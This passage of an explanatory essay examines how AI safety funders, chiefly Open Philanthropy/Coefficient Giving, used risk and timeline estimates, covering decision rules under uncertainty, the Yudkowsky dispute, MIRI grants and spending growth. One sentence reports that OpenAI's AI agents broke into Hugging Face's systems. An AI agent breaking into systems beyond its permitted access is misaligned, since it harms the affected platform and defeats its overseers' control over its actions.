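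Some philosophers respond with imprecise probabilities, which replace a single number with a range. Suppose a research grant lowers the risk by one basis point if it helps and raises it by one if it backfires. The funder cannot narrow the probability that it will help beyond a range of 40% to 80%. A second grant, for monitoring AI systems, is certain to lower the risk by 0.05 basis points.

| Chance that the research helps | Expected reduction from research | Reduction from monitoring |
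|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 basis points | 0.05 basis points |
| 60% | 0.2 basis points | 0.05 basis points |
| 80% | 0.6 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

A funder who wants the best worst case compares the grants' lowest expected values and chooses monitoring. A funder whose best guess is 60% chooses research, which at that figure does four times as much good as monitoring. Sempere's suggestion that funders could stick to work that seems unlikely to backfire is a milder version of the worst-case rule.

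Under that rule, the choice depends only on the bottom of the range. If the funder raised the lower limit from 40% to 53%, research would be the better choice even in the worst case. Someone who cannot name an exact probability will probably find it just as hard to name an exact limit. The rule can also favour keeping the money when every grant might do harm, although doing nothing has unpredictable effects too.

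Robust decision making, a method from long-range policy analysis, tests plans against many possible futures and looks for a plan that does acceptably well in most of them. The figures in this invented example are basis points of risk removed.

| Plan | AI arrives in 2028 | In 2035 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund existing teams | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Train new researchers | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| Do some of each | 6 | 5 | 7 |

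If the three dates are equally likely, training has the highest average, at 6.3, but it achieves nothing if AI arrives early. The mixed plan averages 6.0 and never falls below 5. A funder who requires at least 4 in every case would choose the mixed plan, without estimating how likely each date is. The funder still has to choose the minimum and the list of futures, and a harsh enough future would put every plan below the minimum. The method also conflicts with hits-based giving, which accepts frequent failure.

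Under bracketing, a rule proposed in 2025, a decision-maker sets aside the consequences they are clueless about and acts on the rest. For example, a donor who has no idea how malaria nets will affect the distant future, but knows that they save children now, could buy the nets on that basis. In AI safety, the uncertain consequence is often a grant's main purpose. If a funder cannot tell whether a project raises or lowers the risk of extinction, bracketing removes extinction from the decision and leaves only side benefits, such as fewer accidents with present-day systems.

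The way people group consequences can affect which ones they set aside. Suppose an AI policy has a benefit of 3 in one country and an effect between −4 and 2 elsewhere. A funder who considers each country separately can ignore the uncertain effect and support the policy. A funder who considers the whole world sees a range from −1 to 5 and no longer knows whether the policy helps. A more basic objection is that a consequence can matter even if no one can assess it.

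Defenders of ordinary expected value reply that a funder has to act on a best guess anyway. In the research example, the grant is better than doing nothing only if its chance of helping exceeds 50%, so approving or rejecting it amounts to guessing whether it does.

Refusing to settle on a number can also lose a funder money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the research helps. A funder who puts the probability of that between 40% and 80% might pay no more than $40 for a ticket and sell one for no less than $80. That funder would turn down offers to buy at $45 and sell at $75, although accepting both would bring a certain profit of $30. A cautious funder could avoid this by considering the offers together, but grant applications arrive at different times.

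A best guess can be too unstable to deserve much influence. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Choosing a single number would let him calculate an answer without reducing his uncertainty. None of the main AI safety funders has publicly adopted worst-case rules, robust decision making or bracketing as its method for choosing grants.

### Moral parliaments and portfolios

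A moral parliament gives each worldview seats in proportion to how plausible the funder finds it, then lets the worldviews vote or bargain over the budget. Rethink Priorities has built a tool that lets users choose the seats and the decision rule. Suppose a funder has $10 million and rates three projects as follows, using invented values per dollar:

| Worldview | Seats | Malaria nets | AI safety | Cage campaigns |
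|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 50% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Future people | 30% | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Animals | 20% | 10 | 8 | 500 |

The money depends heavily on how the parliament decides:

| Rule | Malaria nets | AI safety | Cage campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest group decides | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Each group spends its share | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| The highest average value wins | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
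| Members approve any project at least half as good as their favourite | $0 | $10 million | $0 |

AI safety ranks first under averaging because one group values it so highly, and under approval voting because people focused on the present also find it acceptable. Averaging makes sense only if the three groups' values share a unit, which Coefficient Giving doubts. A parliament therefore makes the disagreement easier to see, but the funder still has to choose a decision rule and how many seats each group gets.

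Portfolio tools add assumptions about how quickly returns diminish and how much risk the donor will accept, then search for the best mix of projects. Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund has probably come closest to directing AI safety money with such a tool, because its allocation model can send donations to Longview's AI fund. The S-process also has some features of a moral parliament, but people with budgets take the place of moral theories.

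In 2018 Open Philanthropy also considered treating its worldviews as separate agents that could make deals with each other. One worldview could give up money now in return for more later, when its opportunities might be better. For example, a funder who expected advanced AI soon could spend more on AI safety this decade and repay global health in the next. The two sides would still have to agree on how much to repay if the forecast was wrong.

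## Whether the numbers decided what was funded

An estimate can change how high a funder ranks AI among causes, how fast it spends, or which applicants get money. Almost all the evidence on this comes from Open Philanthropy. Its leaders wrote in 2016 that a forecast had helped raise AI's rank, and in 2026 that timelines were a secondary reason to spend faster. Its long public explanation of a 2016 grant to MIRI contains no estimate of how much the grant would reduce AI risk. People who dealt with the foundation still disagree about what its staff believed between 2016 and 2026 and whether those beliefs affected grants.

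### How a 10% forecast raised AI's rank

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave the forecast behind this decision, which was that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He called the 10% figure moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield a probability of at least 1%.

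He also wrote that without the forecast, AI risk "would probably still be a focus area", but he would not rank it as highly as he planned to. The number therefore affected how much priority AI got, but probably not whether the foundation worked on it at all. He did not say how much lower he would have ranked AI if the figure had been 5%.

The forecast was one of several reasons. In a companion post in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged causes by their importance, how little other people were doing about them, and how much progress seemed possible. Timelines bear mostly on importance. It was much easier to check how little other people were doing. Coefficient Giving's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published before the organization changed its name, listed a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, two institutes with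 budgets of about $1 million a year each, and a couple of newer groups.

Karnofsky called AI a larger "bet" than the foundation's other focus areas that year, though not necessarily in money. Open Philanthropy planned to review its progress after about a year and reconsider how senior staff spent their time. So the forecast probably first affected what senior staff worked on, with large grants coming later.

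Karnofsky based the 10% on survey results and conversations rather than a model. In the survey he found most useful, AI researchers' median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2024, and their average date was 2034. But he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, and he gave much more weight to long technical discussions, especially with three young researchers who were close friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He warned that they were not a representative sample. He also wrote that his view drew on many "undocumented conversations", and that he could not realistically hope to convince readers in one post.

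This is the best-documented case of a number affecting AI safety funding, but outsiders could not check the number. The post also does not show that the forecast came before the decision. Karnofsky had spent a year investigating the question, and the same conversations could have persuaded him both that AI might arrive soon and that it deserved priority.

Later estimates fell on both sides of his threshold. Davidson's first model gave 8% by 2036 and Cotra's gave about 20%, and AI remained a major priority after both. Open Philanthropy may have needed only a figure high enough to take seriously. If so, more precise estimates had little effect on how it ranked AI.

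### The dispute over a 30-year median

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky asked readers to correct his account of Open Philanthropy's history. He believed that the foundation had expected advanced AI in about 30 years, put the risk of ruin at 10% or less, and let these beliefs control its funding. He took Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as typical of its thinking. He also recalled staff telling him in person that the reports represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises.

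Yudkowsky set a demanding standard for contrary evidence. He asked whether, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial money or the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count staff being free to disagree in conversation. He also excluded anything after the release because he thought ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable.

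His memory of what staff told him is direct evidence, but he did not name them or give a date, and he co-founded the organisation that wanted the money. Many of the people who replied to him had received grants from Open Philanthropy or knew its staff, so they had reasons to defend it.

One of them had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley that Open Philanthropy funded. This researcher agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and a 10% risk were a fair summary of the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to technical grants. When the researcher once asked someone at the foundation for their opinion on a question, the person declined to give it because they did not want grantees to adjust their beliefs to match the funder's.

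Yudkowsky thought grantees would adjust anyway, partly because the foundation selected people who suited it and partly because researchers know who pays them. The refusal shows that at least one staff member worried about this problem, but it doesn't show that keeping quiet solved it.

Another commenter, whom Yudkowsky treated as an insider, contradicted the main charge. The commenter had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with earlier AI arrival and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures. According to the commenter, many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence, and many also had a median timeline under 30 years and a risk estimate above 10%. The commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as evidence about timelines but admitted to having presented none about risk.

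The two sides may both be right about the facts. Cotra's model gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, but also a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2036. A funder who accepts both figures may still spend most of its money on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives well before 2050, if a dollar achieves enough more in those scenarios to outweigh their lower probability.

The median forecast could still have reduced total spending. If the chance of early arrival were 50% instead of 20%, each grant aimed at early arrival would look 2.5 times as valuable, and more grants would meet the funding bar. The replies are mostly about what kind of work the foundation funded, so they don't rule this out. The Berkeley researcher did not recall many public communication projects that were ready for funding in 2020, and a shortage of them would have limited spending on that work whatever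 the forecast.

When the insider pressed the point, Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that a funder tends to get papers that do more harm than good if it tells researchers that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but that it would like some papers just in case. The commenter replied that, in that case, Yudkowsky's verdict did not seem to depend on the claims he had asked people to contradict.

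Karnofsky joined the discussion. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, he had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. He confirmed that this described his view for most of the period, and said he might now lower the top of the range to around 50%. He pointed to a post as the best public account of his thinking on timelines in November 2021 and for several years before. He had also defended the biological anchors model that month as a way to set rough limits on the date.

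Yudkowsky's "10% or less" is therefore wrong for the foundation's leader in 2016, who considered 10% the lowest reasonable estimate. But his range of 10% to 90% is too wide to show how his view of the risk affected any particular grant.

Yudkowsky's charge also covered "Oxford EA", meaning effective altruists in and around the university. Toby Ord answered with forecasts recorded at the time. His forum history, *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, describes an exercise he ran in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Each person drew a curve of the probability of AGI by each year, without seeing the others' curves. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

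The middle of those answers, and Ord's own, is 2034, 17 years after the exercise. Written forecasts are better evidence than memories of what people used to think. These forecasts show that most of this group did not have 30-year medians, but they are not evidence about the people who controlled Open Philanthropy's money. The 1 in 10 risk that Ord published in 2020 is exactly Yudkowsky's limit.

People close to the foundation may have had shorter timelines than its reports suggested. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that many people around 2017, including close advisers to the foundation's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. Someone on LessWrong described a confidential 2018 talk whose hosts worked closely with the foundation or advised it. The hosts took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept private,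 because they feared that saying so would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

If that account is accurate, outsiders cannot work out from the published reports what the people advising on grants believed. The account also supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint, since he had asked whether the foundation promoted short timelines in public. Davidson's second model, which had a median of 2043, came out two months after ChatGPT. Someone who worked on the model said that the basic version existed by December 2021 and that review and testing delayed its release.

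### Three grants to MIRI

MIRI is a good test of the charge because Yudkowsky named it and Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in unusual detail. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. MIRI (2016) reported that this was the largest grant it had ever received and that it expected the money to help double its research team.

Open Philanthropy explains on its page for the MIRI grant that staff could have made a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have let MIRI stop worrying about fundraising and hire as fast as it could. Staff chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". They saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it by meeting its full needs. They expected to give similar sums to well-regarded academics, though not the best-funded ones.

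The decision followed a review of five recent results, which MIRI chose from its theoretical research programme. Technical advisers assessed all five, and eight academics reviewed the three that were written up and one unfinished draft. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research, and the staff and advisers then met for a day. They judged the combined output to be about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress.

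Timelines did come up, but the possibility that transformative AI would arrive early was a reason to give MIRI less, the opposite of what Yudkowsky described. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems. MIRI's unusually high estimate of the danger counted in its favour, because staff wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong.

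The foundation gave many other reasons for giving MIRI some money. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values years before most people, MIRI might draw more researchers into the field, and MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The reviewers also knew they might have misjudged the research. Nobody multiplied a probability of catastrophe by the share of that risk MIRI might remove.

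Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2017, sooner than it had planned, and Open Philanthropy added more money in 2019.

| Year | Amount | Average per year | What the foundation said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Serious doubts about the research, but value in MIRI's other effects |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | One excellent outside review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
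| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million | Much the same advantages and drawbacks as before |

If MIRI received the 2017 and 2019 grants in equal yearly parts, together they provided about $2.6 million a year while they overlapped, five times the 2016 amount. In explaining the grants, the foundation mentioned no new estimate of AI risk or timelines. On its 2017 page, it credited a respected machine learning researcher who admired MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Most of the foundation's advisers were still sceptical, but staff now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

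That is an expected value argument without figures. A small chance of a huge benefit justified the money, as in hits-based giving, and one person's opinion was enough to make that chance seem more credible.

Reputation clearly affected the size of the first grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy had made few AI grants by 2016, so a large one would have looked like a strong endorsement. Staff also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter repeated a rumour that academics had called MIRI's people cranks and that Open Philanthropy kept its distance to protect its reputation. The grant pages support a milder version, in which staff cared how others would interpret the amount but also had real doubts about the research.

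The same few people influenced both the forecast and the grant. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, whose discussions helped Karnofsky reach his 10% forecast, were also three of the four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers. The fourth, Paul Christiano, had thought about such questions the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI. A different choice of advisers could have changed both AI's rank and MIRI's funding, even if the formulas had stayed the same.

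These three grants don't show whether Yudkowsky is right about the following years. They came before Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports, so staff could not have based them on those reports. If staff later told MIRI that the reports represented the foundation's view, they were discussing decisions that these pages do not cover.

### Spending compared with the estimates

If the estimates had determined the budget, spending should have changed after the estimates changed. The table shows the foundation's AI safety giving alongside the forecasts from each period.

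| Year | AI safety giving | Main estimates since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $4.1 million | Karnofsky: at least 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
| 2024 | $168 million | Cotra: median of 2053, later 2040. Carlsmith: 5% risk, later over 10%. Davidson: 8% by 2036, later a median of 2043 |
| 2025 | $351 million | Kokotajlo: median of late 2029 for an automated coder |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | Kokotajlo: the same milestone by mid-2028 |

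The 2018 figure comes from the nine grants in Sempere's experiment, and the others are Coefficient Giving's own totals, so the figures may not cover quite the same work. Single-year totals can also be misleading, because a three-year grant counts entirely in the year the foundation makes it. MIRI's 2017 grant was almost as large as all nine 2018 grants combined.

Even so, the foundation's giving has grown far more than the estimates alone can explain. If each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk and the funding bar stays fixed, the best amount to spend is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's revision of that probability from 5% to 10% would then double the budget. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median date for AGI from 2050 to 2030 triples the recommended rate of spending at medium difficulty. Together, the two changes justify a sixfold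 increase, while the foundation's giving has grown about 240-fold since 2018.

Giving grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, but that match is probably a coincidence, because Carlsmith had revised his estimate in 2022, the same year Cotra moved her median to 2040.

ChatGPT may explain the rest. Yudkowsky thought that it, rather than anything Open Philanthropy or MIRI did, finally got people to take the subject seriously. But its release and almost all the formal estimates fall between the first two rows of the table, so the dates can't separate their effects. The success of chatbots also made AI companies far more valuable, so ChatGPT's release could have shortened people's timelines, made the subject respectable and enriched future donors.

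The FTX Future Fund is a clearer example of how much funding depends on a donor's fortune. It closed because the FTX exchange went bankrupt, not because anyone had shown its estimates were wrong.

Funders now expect much more money. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimates that $370 billion in philanthropic assets would be created if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That is 200 times what Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in 2026, though donors will spend much of it on other causes and over many years. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the two companies go public.

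This would tie AI safety budgets to the share prices of the companies that safety researchers examine. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A fall in AI shares could shrink the next round of such grants, even if the danger had not changed.

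### Too few people to give the money away

A shortage of grantmakers can also keep spending below the level the estimates support. In its 2026 hiring appeal, Coefficient Giving named this shortage as the main limit on its AI work.

The MIRI review shows why funders run short of staff time. Dewey spent 100 hours assessing MIRI for a $500,000 grant. At that rate, giving away $1 billion would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full-time for a year, not counting advisers and outside reviewers. Larger grants take less work per dollar, and few applicants are as hard to assess as MIRI was. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, so funders can give away large sums even when they are short of staff.

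The shortage makes estimates affect funding more slowly and less directly. A funder that raises its estimate of the risk can hire more grantmakers, but they need time to learn the field, so spending may not rise for a year or two. Until then, the funder's choices depend partly on which proposals its existing staff can judge quickly. This delay could explain why the foundation was slow to expand technical safety funding, but so could Yudkowsky's explanation that the foundation did not expect AI soon. The foundation's hiring plans and rejected applications from those years would help distinguish between the two explanations.

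### GiveWell's billion dollars

The best recent evidence on timing comes from funding for malaria nets and vaccines. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommended programmes for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Some readers concluded that AI wealth and short timelines now determined the budget for bed nets.

The main reason for the increase, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), is that Good Ventures and other funders will probably have much more to give in the coming years. This favours spending now. Suppose donors plan to give $1 billion to health programmes this year and $1 billion next year, and then learn that newcomers will add another $1 billion next year. The best opportunities get funded first, so the last dollar next year will do less good than another dollar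 this year. If the original donors move $500 million from next year to this year, both years get $1.5 billion and the last dollar does about equal good in each.

This argument requires a forecast of wealth, but not of when transformative AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving wrote that much of the expected money depends on "some extremely volatile assets", which it did not name. Given Berger's prediction, these are probably shares in AI companies. If so, the decision depends indirectly on investors' expectations about AI, though investors need not expect transformative AI.

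Timelines also affected funding. If transformative AI arrives safely, it could make the world so rich that health charities have much less left to do. A funder with a fixed sum for global health should spend it sooner if it thinks such AI is more likely or closer. Shorter timelines therefore raised Coefficient Giving's health budget for 2026, although one might have expected them to move money from health to AI. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about as much to AI safety that year as it promised GiveWell.

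The foundation approved the increase even though Berger and a colleague, Otis, disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Good Ventures had also long wanted to spend faster, and its staff advisers now gave that preference more weight. Coefficient Giving does not say how much each reason added, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commitment would have been $900 million or $500 million without the AI forecast.

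GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) also predicts "substantial new philanthropic resources" but does not mention AI. GiveWell attributes its growth to a larger and more experienced team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower funding bar. Its research staff grew from 38 to 79 in two years. If it gives away $1 billion in 2026, as it thinks it may, it will give nearly $13 million per researcher.

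So much of the new money went to GiveWell partly because Coefficient Giving could hand over a large part of its spending to a partner it trusted, with little extra work for its own staff. GiveWell's programmes can also absorb more money than the research and advocacy that Coefficient Giving funds elsewhere in global health.

Unlike in the MIRI grants, cost-effectiveness estimates had a clear effect here. Coefficient Giving lowered its global health bar from about 2,000x to 1,000x. By its own conversion, the new bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell had just lowered its bar from 8 times that benchmark to 6. Even the weakest programmes GiveWell would approve therefore did more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving now required, and moving money to GiveWell's programmes brought the two bars closer. GiveWell expects its lower bar to allow about $90 million of grants this year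 that it might not otherwise have made.

The bar for health funding fell because the foundation expected more money, not because it had found that bed nets or vaccines worked better. AI funding may have grown for a similar reason. Coefficient Giving had already increased its total giving by more than 50% in 2025, and in 2026 it was accelerating "across the board". Richer donors would explain why health and AI budgets rose together, which a higher estimate of AI risk alone would not.

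Coefficient Giving calls the billion dollars a one-off surge and warns that the money it expects may never arrive. In that case it would have less to spend in later years and might have to raise its bar for health grants again, even if AI forecasts stayed the same.
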